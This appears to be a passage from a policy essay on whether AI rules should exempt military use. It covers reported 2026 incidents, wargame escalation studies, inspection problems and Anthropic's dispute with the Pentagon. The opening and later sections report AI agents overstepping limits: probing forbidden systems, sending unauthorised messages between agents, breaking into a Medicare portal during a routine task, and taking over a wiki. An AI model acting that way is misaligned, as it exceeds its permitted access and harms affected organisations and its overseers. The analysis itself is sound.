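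OpenAI's investigators reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model. They found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the computer system and unauthorised messages between agents had both become more common as the run went on. The training process rewarded some of the probing, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more likely to do it later. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, and traced the behaviour to more than two months before the attack. This supports the first premise, since the model developed the behaviour before it had any outside user.

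But training wasn't the whole cause. OpenAI had given the agents some problems that may have no solution, a lot of computing time to keep trying, and fewer safeguards than its products have. In comments for the Science Media Centre, Albert Zomaya, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, objects to calling this an AI "going rogue", because the agent was pursuing a hacking task with some of its usual restrictions removed. Anthropic similarly considers its own incidents closer to operational failure than to misalignment. Its staff had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access, so the models mistook real companies for part of the exercise.

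These objections fit some cases better than others. The Medicare agent was given a question about skin medicines, not a hacking task, so its instructions don't explain why it broke in. The Anthropic models also responded differently to evidence that their targets were real. The oldest carried on, another concluded, despite the evidence, that it was still in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic rightly cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison, but these differences are what we would expect if trained habits matter as well as the set-up.

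The first premise needs correcting because the hazard comes partly from training and partly from how people run the model. This would support a civilian-military line only if the two sides ran their models in reliably different ways, which isn't obvious. A military cyber unit testing what a model can attack would have the same reasons as OpenAI to set hard problems and remove safeguards.

| Case | Builder | Operator | Victims | Reach of a civilian-only rule |
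|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Anthropic | A group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state | About 30 targets, including companies and government bodies | The developer but not the operators |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | An Australian government agency | Builder and operator |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Hugging Face, a customer of Modal, and OpenAI itself | Builder and operator |
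| Anthropic's tests, from April 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic, with a testing partner | Three organisations and the owners of other affected systems | Builder and operator |

Supporters of a civilian-only rule could fairly point out that it covers the developer in each of these incidents, whichever definition of "civilian" the drafter chooses. But the rule might still miss the incidents if other clauses are badly drafted. For example, the research exclusion in the Council of Europe's convention, which has nothing to do with defence, might exempt the unreleased model that led the Hugging Face attack.

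Suppose a defence ministry had licensed the same model and run the same test on its own network for a military purpose. The agents could have attacked the same company, but under a military exclusion based on purpose, the ministry wouldn't have to tell the civilian regulator. The developer couldn't report the incident either if it never heard about it.

### Whose incidents become public

A company was the operator in all of the 2026 cases. But an incident has to get through several stages before anyone outside can count it, so the record can't support the conclusion that companies are where frontier AI goes wrong, or that the civilian-military line is in the right place.

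AI incidents can go unnoticed by both the developers and the organisations affected. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs in the weeks before the breach. OpenAI then took a week to discover that its agents were responsible. Anthropic found its earliest incident about three months late, and the two affected organisations it initially managed to contact hadn't noticed anything. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at an Australian parliamentary hearing that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if the company hadn't written to the agency, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

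Whoever notices a breach must also report it. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August but didn't email the agency until 10 September, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later. OpenAI has now told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents of this kind.

In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for software developers and left roughly 17,000 posts there. Researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reconstructed the episode from the wiki's edit history. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it hadn't disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

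Legal requirements to report AI incidents vary by jurisdiction. Fortune (2026) reports that no US legislation obliged OpenAI to disclose incidents like the one on the wiki. California's SB 53 requires reports of major incidents, but unwanted posts on a disused website would presumably not qualify. The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. The European Commission confirmed that it received a report about the wiki but wouldn't say when.

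Someone must also publish a report of an incident before it can appear in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that researchers use to study AI failures. The database's entry on the Medicare breach lists the number of published reports behind it.

All these obstacles apply to military incidents, as does the secrecy that Sullivan described. An outside group could hardly reconstruct events on a classified network the way the Nightingale Collective did from a public wiki. If a military agent broke into a foreign system, the victim might also keep quiet to avoid revealing what it had detected. The one state operation among these cases became public because it ran on a company's servers and the company chose to report it.

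This means that nobody outside the armed forces can compare military and civilian rates of AI failure. The military rate may be low, possibly because armed forces use agents cautiously, but without that comparison the public record can't support a permanent exclusion on the ground that military AI rarely causes serious harm. The argument from training is unaffected, because it rests on both sides using the same models.

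Excluding armed forces from a rule can also hide the evidence needed to review the exclusion. If they don't have to report incidents, the officials who review the exemption five years later will know as little as they do today. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents that involve AI. If it goes ahead, it will have to decide whether its own defence department must report. Even confidential reports to a cleared inspector would give a future reviewer more evidence than no reports at all.

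### Whether military settings make the same failure worse

Even if civilian and military AI fail for the same reasons, the damage may differ. Boulanin and colleagues judge that technical failures in most civilian uses of AI have no immediate effect on peace and security. When a hospital's scheduling tool fails, people wait longer. A failure in a system that helps choose targets can kill people within minutes, and a failure in one that advises commanders during a crisis could increase the risk of escalation, even to nuclear war.

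The Hugging Face incident suggests how this might happen without any weapon. Five days passed between Hugging Face's announcement of the breach and OpenAI's public admission that its agents were responsible. That delay was unpleasant for a software company, but if the agents had belonged to an army and the servers to a rival's defence ministry, the rival would have spent those five days trying to decide whether the breach was a deliberate attack. Boulanin and colleagues raise a related worry that, after a large cyber incident, politicians may blame a particular state and call for retaliation before the facts are clear.

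The objection is right that military use can raise the stakes, but the severity of harm depends on what a system can reach and what authority it has, and military status is only a rough guide to either. An army's payroll assistant can do less damage than an agent with access to a civilian power grid. Forlini mentions a bank or a hospital, neither of them military, as places where a breach like the one at Hugging Face could have had more serious consequences.

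Whether the setting is civilian or military makes even less difference for biological weapons. If a model gives someone real help in making a contagious pathogen, the number of deaths depends on the pathogen and the response to it, not on whether the outbreak started in a state laboratory or a garage.

Greater severity is also an odd reason for an exemption. If the same fault does more damage on a military network, that is a reason to look for it earlier, while the developer still has the model, and to add safeguards wherever someone connects the model to weapons or to an adversary's systems.

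## What militaries use AI for

A defender of a military exclusion might argue that most military AI is too routine to cause a catastrophe, since it mostly orders spare parts, drafts reports and sorts images. Horowitz and Kahn make a similar claim, without a count to support it. They expect the most common uses of AI to be commercial uses and military uses that don't involve weapons. Other people's counts of users, projects and contracts suggest that the claim is roughly right about American office staff but doubtful about what the Chinese military buys.

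### The Pentagon's office platform

The largest user figures come from GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for giving its staff commercial AI models. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, when only about 80,000 staff used commercial AI tools. By the end of August 2026 it had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million, according to Fortune (2026), and the Pentagon was adding military versions of ChatGPT and Grok. In September, a senior official gave a higher figure of more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026).

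It's hard to tell how much these people use it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, claimed in June that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). Eleven days later, the Pentagon's AI office said that over 1.6 million people had used GenAI.mil at least once since its launch (CDAO, 2026). Both figures could be right only if nearly everyone who had tried the platform had become a daily user.

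The number of prompts makes that unlikely. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts by late May. That is about 44 prompts per user in a little over five months, or roughly two a week. People who joined late pull the average down, but use still looks light. The September figure is more informative than the earlier totals because it covers a single week, so it excludes anyone who tried the platform once in January and never came back.

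The tasks officials describe are mostly clerical. Michael's examples were writing a job description and drafting an annual report to Congress, which he said took five hours instead of 200. Staff had built 100,000 agents on the platform by April, according to DefenseScoop (2026), and CDAO counted "hundreds of thousands" by June. That month, CDAO also moved a search tool for more than 50,000 defence policy documents onto the platform.

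MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes an Army chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, that tells recruiters which waiver an applicant needs. It also reports that an agent officers built with the 101st Airborne Division cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15, and that another cut a reporting task for the football World Cup from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

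Logistics is a large field too. The Defense Logistics Agency supports $55–60 billion of supply-chain activity a year, and some weapon parts take two to five years to reach the forces. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026), the agency wants to predict shortages early enough to order parts in time, but it is still cleaning up the data it would need.

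These are success stories that officials chose to tell. In June, Fortune (2026) noted that fewer than half of the Pentagon's employees were using AI and that nobody yet knew whether the work it produced was any good. The clerical share of prompts is probably very high, but it can't be calculated because the published totals don't break prompts down by task.

But a count of GenAI.mil users was almost bound to show mostly office work, because the platform mostly serves office staff. The Pentagon built it to relieve staff of drudgery, and Michael said he was talking about "the average employee", not the forces in Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East. He was describing the launch of Gemini on unclassified networks, whereas secret work needs a separate cloud with no connection to other systems. Counting users also gives a recruiter the same weight as an officer who plans air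 strikes, and any large organisation has far more people in jobs like the recruiter's.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found at least 685 Pentagon AI projects, according to Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022). The Army had about 232, the Navy 215, the Air Force 80, the Marine Corps 33 and other defence bodies about 125. Most were still in research and development. The projects ranged from uncrewed vehicles to target recognition, but the figures group them by service and type of funding, not by task, so they don't show whether most military AI is routine. The auditors also considered their data incomplete, and the count predates the spread of chatbots.

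### What the Chinese military has bought

*Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides military AI by task. The researchers started with 18,354 public equipment contracts that the Chinese military and state-owned defence firms awarded between April and November 2020. They searched the titles for words such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm" and removed false matches by hand, which left 343 contracts related to AI or autonomy. They gave each contract one of seven labels, or "other".

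| Application | Contracts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent and autonomous vehicles | 121 | 35% |
| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | 63 | 18% |
| Predictive maintenance and logistics | 38 | 11% |
| Information and electronic warfare | 29 | 8% |
| Simulation and training | 22 | 6% |
| Command and control | 15 | 4% |
| Automated target recognition | 14 | 4% |
| Other (the remainder) | 41 | 12% |

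Logistics and intelligence analysis together make up 29% of these contracts. Adding simulation and training brings the total to 36%, and also adding everything under "other" brings it to 48%. Taken literally, then, the claim that most military AI is routine logistics and analysis is false in this sample.

Under a looser definition, where "routine" means anything outside target recognition, command and control, and information and electronic warfare, the share rises to 83%. Most of the increase comes from vehicles, and the contracts contain too little detail to classify them. Most of the vehicle contracts were for aircraft, and CSET found it hard to tell an autonomous aircraft from one that a person flies remotely. Some were for collision-avoidance sensors, and others were for clusters of drones that a larger aircraft would launch.

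"Analysis" is also hard to classify. The intelligence category includes software for translating foreign documents, as well as satellite image analysis and undersea sensing, which a navy could use to find another navy's ships. Whether such analysis is routine depends on who receives the results and how they use them.

The table counts each contract once, although the contracts ranged in value from $1,300 for an alarm system to $3 million for a platform that manages drone data. They also date from 2020, before language models were useful for staff work, so the clerical share is probably higher now.

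By contrast, secrecy probably makes the 4% in the table too low. About a quarter of the 66,207 procurement notices from those months were confidential or secret, as were just over half of the notices that set out what a unit required. CSET thinks the military's most significant command-and-control projects are probably classified. Outsiders cannot tell how large any undercount is.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) provides newer Chinese data from many more documents. It covers 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 that listed a price totaled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. The data doesn't provide a newer table because the study was about suppliers and sorted companies rather than tasks. McFaul and colleagues warn that the public notices may not be representative of all the military's purchases and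 almost certainly understate them.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), by a related team, examines what the Chinese military was seeking, using more than 9,000 unclassified requests for proposals from the same two years. It does not count the requests by task because some gave too little detail and others combined several tasks, so the totals could mislead. The 2020 table may have the same problem.

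What they describe is mostly far from clerical, although they chose to concentrate on command, intelligence and targeting and mostly left out robotics, engineering and training. The requests include:

- a system for controlling more than 80 aircraft at once, at distances of over 200 miles;
- tools for detecting US ships and submarines;
- software for making deepfakes, and for recognising people by their face or by the way they walk.

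Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes another request, for a system to command groups of uncrewed vehicles that would run on DeepSeek, a Chinese company's general-purpose model. These requests show that the Chinese military wants AI for much more than ordering parts, but they don't prove that anyone delivered a working product. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments, and none was for a major weapons system.

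There is even less data to count elsewhere. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a report by a Harvard study group, describes how NATO has adopted the Maven Smart System, software from the US data company Palantir for combining intelligence and identifying targets. The report also gives examples from several other countries, ranging from maintenance forecasts to drone swarms, but we can't use these examples to work out what share of military AI use each kind makes up.

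### Targeting and strike planning

Some high-stakes uses have become public during wars, though the total number is harder to establish. Israel used two systems, Lavender and the Gospel, to identify targets in Gaza. According to Sullivan, the number of targets the Israeli military identified there rose from 50 a year to 100 a day. We can't tell from this increase how many of the targets were correct, but reviewers would have had far less time for each one unless the military expanded its reviewing staff as quickly.

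Ukraine used another Palantir product to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence. According to the Belfer Center's report, this helped Ukraine find Russian troops and carry out long-range strikes during the recapture of Kherson. Ukraine has also invited foreign firms to test new weapons at the front. Sullivan describes a programme called Test in Ukraine that gives these firms real-time data on how their weapons perform in combat, while Ukrainian soldiers and civilians suffer the consequences of any failures.

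US forces reportedly used Claude in their operations against Iran in 2026, and there is some dispute about what such tools do. Michael says that specialists still draw up target lists "independent of AI". He says AI then helps decide when to strike, based on the weather, the position of allied forces and the risk of friendly fire. Outsiders can't check this account. Even if it is accurate, the timing of a strike affects who is nearby when the weapon lands.

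It also exposes a problem with Horowitz and Kahn's version of the claim, which uses decision support as its example of a military use without a weapon. Decision support includes both software that advises a commander when to bomb something and software that advises him how many tyres to order. Counting both under one heading will turn up a great deal of AI that looks harmless.

In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues avoid this by asking whether a system contributes to a decision to use lethal force, even if it only gives advice. They list 26 examples of military systems with publicly documented AI or uncrewed capabilities, 14 of them in deployment by 2024. Seven of the 26 are for command and control, including Lavender and Maven. The rest are drones, ground vehicles, ships and submarines.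 They picked the examples to illustrate a problem, so the list can't be used to estimate what share of military AI each use makes up. It shows that these uses had moved past the research stage in several countries, including Russia, Turkey, Iran and Ukraine.

Their main technical worry is brittleness, meaning that a model's performance can collapse in conditions unlike those it was trained or tested in. For example, a targeting model trained on pictures of vehicles in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert, and the operator may not be able to tell that anything is wrong.

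People make these mistakes too. Sullivan cites military research that traced about half of the incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification, well before any of these systems existed. The Belfer Center's report describes software that pauses an attack if it detects civilians passing through the area or the symbols that mark humanitarian sites. Such a tool might save lives. Errors in this work can do serious harm, but they are not necessarily more likely with AI than with an exhausted analyst.

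### Advice in a crisis

None of these counts has a category for nuclear early warning or for advice to leaders in a nuclear crisis, where an error could do the most harm. The closest examples in the public documents are Chinese military requests, found by Probasco and colleagues, for systems that would gather news, social media and business data and forecast social unrest and political tension. At least one request was for software to help commanders plan a response to "major international and domestic events". Probasco and colleagues worry that it will become harder to send a rival a clear signal in a crisis if software interprets it.

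Researchers have had language models play out simulated crises to see how they might behave in that role. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model lead eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the copies could send messages and choose from a fixed list of actions, from peace negotiations to a nuclear attack. A separate model then described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in simulations that began with a calm world, an invasion or a cyberattack.

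All five models escalated to some degree, in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up their arms even when the scenario started calmly, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. The most erratic model was a version of GPT-4 that had not yet been trained to be a helpful and cautious chatbot. A military that wanted a less restricted model might therefore get more erratic advice.

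In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play 21 games against each other as the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. On each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then chose an action from a scale running from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, but no model ever gave in to its opponent, even when it was losing badly. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a time limit but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

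These results are alarming but hard to apply. The models were playing leaders, whereas a real system would presumably advise a person who could ignore it. The models may also have treated the crisis as a game to win, since nothing in it could hurt anyone. We would need to see experienced officials play the same games to know whether 95% is unusually high. Both studies tested only particular models and instructions, so others might produce calmer behaviour.

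I would not use either experiment to estimate the chance of a nuclear war. 

The results do give a reason to test a model before anyone asks it for advice in a crisis. The deadline result complicates such testing, because a tester who ran only the open-ended games would have concluded that GPT-5.2 was cautious. The models were ordinary commercial products from three of the Pentagon's suppliers.

### Why a share of uses is not a share of risk

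Suppose the claim about routine use is true by a wide margin, so that of 1,000 military deployments of AI, 950 are routine and 50 are high-stakes. Suppose also that each routine deployment carries one unit of expected harm, meaning the probability of a harmful failure multiplied by its severity, and each high-stakes deployment carries 100. The routine deployments would then carry 950 units in total and the high-stakes ones 5,000, so the 5% of deployments that are high-stakes would account for about 84% of the expected harm.

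The numbers are invented, so it helps to see how the result changes with them. If *s* is the high-stakes share of deployments and each high-stakes deployment has *r* times the expected harm of a routine one, high-stakes deployments account for *sr* / (*sr* + 1 − *s*) of the expected harm. With *s* at 5%, that fraction is about 34% if *r* is 10, half if *r* is 19, and 98% if *r* is 1,000. Even with *s* at 1%, it is about half if *r* is 100.

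Nobody has measured *r*. It could be well below 100 for some targeting tools if commanders check the output carefully, and a tool that prevents more mistakes than it causes would reduce harm overall. It could be in the millions for advice in a nuclear crisis, since one very bad failure would do more harm than a recruiting chatbot could do in a century. The average would then depend almost entirely on a few systems that no public count includes.

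So we can learn very little about the overall danger of military AI from the proportion that is routine. Even if the Pentagon published every GenAI.mil prompt, we would know *s* for its office platform but still know nothing about *r*.

The calculation also treats all routine deployments as mild, which understates the risk of some of them. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal had a routine task, but it had internet access and kept going when it couldn't find the figures. A military agent that tracks spare parts could do the same on a network where the neighbouring systems matter more. Many of the agents on GenAI.mil may be little more than chatbots with saved instructions, which couldn't do this, but a count of agents doesn't separate them from agents that could.

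Routine data can also become sensitive. Garrett Lee, a sales executive in the security division of Broadcom, a chip and software company, gives a hypothetical example in MeriTalk's report on the Army's tools. An AI system has access to maintenance schedules, supply records, equipment data and deployment plans, each of which the military protects properly. Somebody asks it which units will have trouble being ready over the next 60 days. The answer is a list of the force's weak points that wasn't in any of the documents, and an enemy would find it more useful than most military secrets.

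Finally, the calculation adds up deployments as if each failed independently. Two million people on GenAI.mil are using a few models from a few companies, so one flaw in a model could affect a great many harmless tasks on the same day. That might only disrupt the Pentagon's paperwork for a week. The harm could be much worse if the flaw let an outsider read what staff had typed or uploaded.

A ban on "military AI", or a licensing scheme for every military use, would cover the recruiting chatbot Staff Sgt. Star, the policy search tool and the forecasts of spare-part shortages, and it would use up inspectors' time on systems that hardly need inspecting. To avoid this, drafters can exempt routine administration by name and specify what access a system can have and still count as routine. Exempting the armed forces altogether would also exempt the software that plans strikes.

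## Whether outsiders can tell civilian from military use

A rule that exempts an army's recruiting chatbot but covers its strike-planning software works only if somebody outside the army can tell them apart. Under a national law, that might be a regulator with legal powers, but under a treaty it would have to be a foreign inspector or a rival's spy agency.

Armies used dual-use technology long before AI. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why states have managed to limit some dual-use technologies but not others. They attribute the difference to two properties of the technology.

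### Detection and disclosure

*Distinguishability* is how easily an outside observer can tell military from civilian use. A battleship's heavy guns and armour make it easy to tell from a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by what the technology looks like, how factories make it, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version to military use. When distinguishability is low, observers need more information to detect cheating, often from inspectors on site.

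*Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It determines how much an inspector would learn beyond whether a state is complying. Suppose two states ban armed drones and agree to inspect each other's commercial drone factories. The inspectors could check that nobody was fitting weapons, but they would also learn how many unarmed military drones the other side could build in a war and how its best commercial power systems work.

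If a technology is highly integrated and its military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones, the inspections that would catch cheating are too risky for states to allow. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

### What happened with 24 weapon technologies

They tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, from firearms to cyber tools, and graded each one high or low on both properties. Some grades changed over time, so there were 29 cases in total. For each case they looked at whether states reached an agreement, how the parties planned to check it, and whether detection or disclosure had worried the negotiators.

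| Combination | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | 2 | The superpowers limited both long-range missiles (from 1970) and early space weapons |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | 16 | States limited many of these, relying on their own intelligence or on tightly restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | 6 | States reached agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons, but not on early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles |
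| Hard to distinguish, many uses | 5 | Almost no agreements; the exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, has major verification problems |

Nuclear technology is a useful contrast with AI. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for a bomb, and nobody can tell from outside the plant which purpose it serves. States let IAEA inspectors in because nuclear plants are fairly isolated from everything else a country does, so an inspector who sees all of one learns very little about the host's tanks or radar. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviets would use inspectors to steal civil nuclear technology, but they raised no concern about secrets beyond the nuclear programme.

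Satellites were harder, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock with it to sabotage it. The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978, but three rounds failed to produce an agreement. The Soviets kept asking to include the Space Shuttle in the ban, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove that it was harmless. Inspections might have helped, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that they could reveal too much about American military and civilian systems.

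Even forced access doesn't always let outsiders detect military production. After the First World War, Allied inspectors made repeated surprise visits to German factories, many of which could make both civilian and military goods. One firm still produced artillery under the guise of railway work.

The pattern in the table fits the theory, but the evidence for the dead zone is only five cases, one of which is motor vehicles. The grades are also judgements by researchers who presumably knew how each negotiation had ended. Space is the most persuasive case because the same technology moved from the easiest category into the dead zone, and agreements stopped. The end of détente could also explain why they stopped, but Vaynman and Volpe reply that the satellite talks had stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and that the same two governments signed a missile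 treaty that June.

AI isn't one of the 24 technologies because the dataset leaves out components and tools that only improve other weapons. Vaynman and Volpe predict in their conclusion that AI will fall in the dead zone and that efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges", which is a reasonable extrapolation rather than a finding. In an appendix, they quickly grade some of the excluded technologies and put semiconductors and high-performance computers in the dead zone too. But they excluded such things partly because states have had little reason to limit them, so a lack of treaties would prove little.

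The theory is also about states that distrust each other. A national regulator can compel a company to answer questions, and a government can give its own inspectors security clearance. The dead zone is therefore a stronger objection to drawing a civilian-military line in a treaty than in a domestic law.

### Where a general-purpose model gives itself away

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) applies distinguishability to foundation models, the general-purpose models that developers adapt for many tasks. Hickey, who works at OpenAI, argues that distinguishability varies across four overlapping stages of a model's development and use.

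| Stage | Rating | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Data low, algorithms very low, computing power low to medium | Sharing information between developers and governments; tracking chips; developing different hardware for different uses |
| Capabilities | No fixed rating; falls as models become more general, learn more about sensitive fields, or become harder to predict | Testing models, including for military tasks, and sharing the less sensitive results |
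| Use cases | Hardware high, software medium, information environment medium | Limiting weapons platforms; watching for misuse of AI services; joint civilian and military assessments |
| Deployment | No fixed rating; rises if civilian and military models specialise, falls if civilian advances carry over to armies | Red lines for military competition; clearer rules on military testing and on developers' work with armed forces |

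The ratings for inputs are low because the same chips can run a climate model or a war simulation. A developer can also train a civilian model at great expense and then cheaply convert it to military use with a small set of military data. An inspector would learn more from that small dataset than from the huge one used to train the original model, but it is also the one a state would most want to hide.

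Looking at a model's capabilities also makes it hard to tell civilian from military use. Military strategy and running a business both require long-term planning, so an observer who learns that a model plans well still doesn't know what anyone intends to do with it.

Hardware is the only item in the table that Hickey rates high. His example is Aegis, an American missile-defence system that can stop short- and medium-range missiles but is little use against long-range ones. In 2009 Vladimir Putin supported its deployment in the Black Sea because it could defend against Iran without threatening Russia's missiles. A general-purpose model has no comparable limits to reassure a rival.

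However, outsiders can't tell from seeing a launcher which model is running inside it. Hickey concedes that this would be difficult to confirm because software is so easy to change. Much of the relevant military software, such as tools that rank targets or advise commanders, also needs no special hardware.

The ratings are one person's judgement, and the one for deployment is dated. In 2024 Hickey thought armed forces had integrated foundation models only to a very limited extent. GenAI.mil has launched since then, and by his reasoning the spread of commercial models through the Pentagon makes civilian and military use harder to tell apart. Drones may remain an exception, because they need quick answers from small onboard computers and so tend to use different models from an office chatbot.

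### One model and four customers

Hickey expects most computing for frontier models to stay in large data centres. Suppose a cloud company runs one model in one of them for a hospital, a shipping firm, an army logistics command and a targeting cell (a small unit that selects and checks targets).

A satellite image would show the data center's size and perhaps its heat, but not who its customers are. An inspector inside would see rows of identical chips and, if the company let her examine the stored files, four copies of the same file.

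The company's account records would be more useful. They would probably be enough for a rule based on who the user is, if all four customers had signed up in their own names. But a contractor might hold the army's account, or the shipping firm might be carrying ammunition under a military contract.

To enforce a rule based on purpose, outsiders would need to see the requests sent to the model, and even these may not reveal the purpose. A shipping firm and a military logistics command might both ask for the fastest route for 400 containers when one port has closed, and neither has to say whether the containers hold rice or artillery shells. A military targeting cell might ask the model to count the lorries in an aerial photograph, and a shipping firm might ask for the same count to see how busy a port is.

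To be certain which uses were military, the inspector would have to read many requests and find out what the customers did with the answers. She would then have seen patients' records, the shipping firm's prices, the army's movements and a list of targets. No customer would be happy about this, and the army would never agree to it if she worked for a rival state.

Automatic monitoring could reduce how much inspectors have to read, but not eliminate it. Suppose the company has 10,000 customers, 10 of which do military targeting, and a program catches nine of those 10 while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Inspectors would have to look inside about 109 flagged accounts to find the nine. These numbers are invented, but the problem generally arises when the forbidden use is rare and looks like ordinary work.

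In practice the targeting cell would probably use a separate, secret network. Moving military work to its own servers makes a boundary based on who uses the model easier to check, because outsiders can tell a guarded building leased to a defence ministry from a hospital. But it makes one based on what the model is used for harder to check, because outsiders can no longer see whether the model is choosing targets or processing payroll.

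### Anthropic's attempt to hold the line by contract

A model's developer should be more likely than most outsiders to know how an army uses the model. In 2026 Anthropic tried to keep a limit on the purposes its models could be used for in its agreement with the Pentagon, which led to a long legal fight.

The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic wanted to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Anthropic thought current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger both troops and civilians. It also thought mass surveillance of Americans violated their fundamental rights.

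The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, as NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports. The Pentagon objects to a supplier having a say over lawful military work. Thayer (2026) makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He argues that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but that an army can't plan around a vital supplier that reserves control over how the army uses its product.

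That is a serious concern, since nobody wants to discover during an operation that the software won't perform a task. But if the Pentagon doesn't want the two uses, a clause forbidding them should hardly constrain it, unless the clause also forbids uses it does want.

Anthropic and the Pentagon describe the line differently. In November, Emil Michael complained on CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out managing a battlefield and developing weapons, which is far more than two exceptions. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him asking who is in the Pentagon's supply chain "besides weapons developers". Perhaps he was describing the company's general terms of service, while Anthropic was describing what it had asked for in negotiations. Either way, a line based on purpose isn't much use if the parties to the contract can't agree where it is.

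After the talks failed in February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk". This label lets the Pentagon keep a supplier's products out of its contracts, and it normally applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hegseth made it formal on 3 March under two different laws, which is why two courts have since reached opposite results. (The export controls that the Commerce Department briefly placed on two Anthropic models in June were a separate matter.)

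Anthropic won in California, where Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that one of the designations was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). The government had also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record behind these actions "slim".

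On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one, upholding the other designation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority required only a reasonable concern about risk, not bad intent on Anthropic's part. The government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought that this law, like the one in the California case, required malicious intent.

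On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had made its decision first and found its reasons afterwards. They also warned that developers would stop building in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a ban. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, saying the case raised no broadly important legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

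Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending when he wrote on 20 November, so the designation remained in force. By then, Michael was saying the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities".

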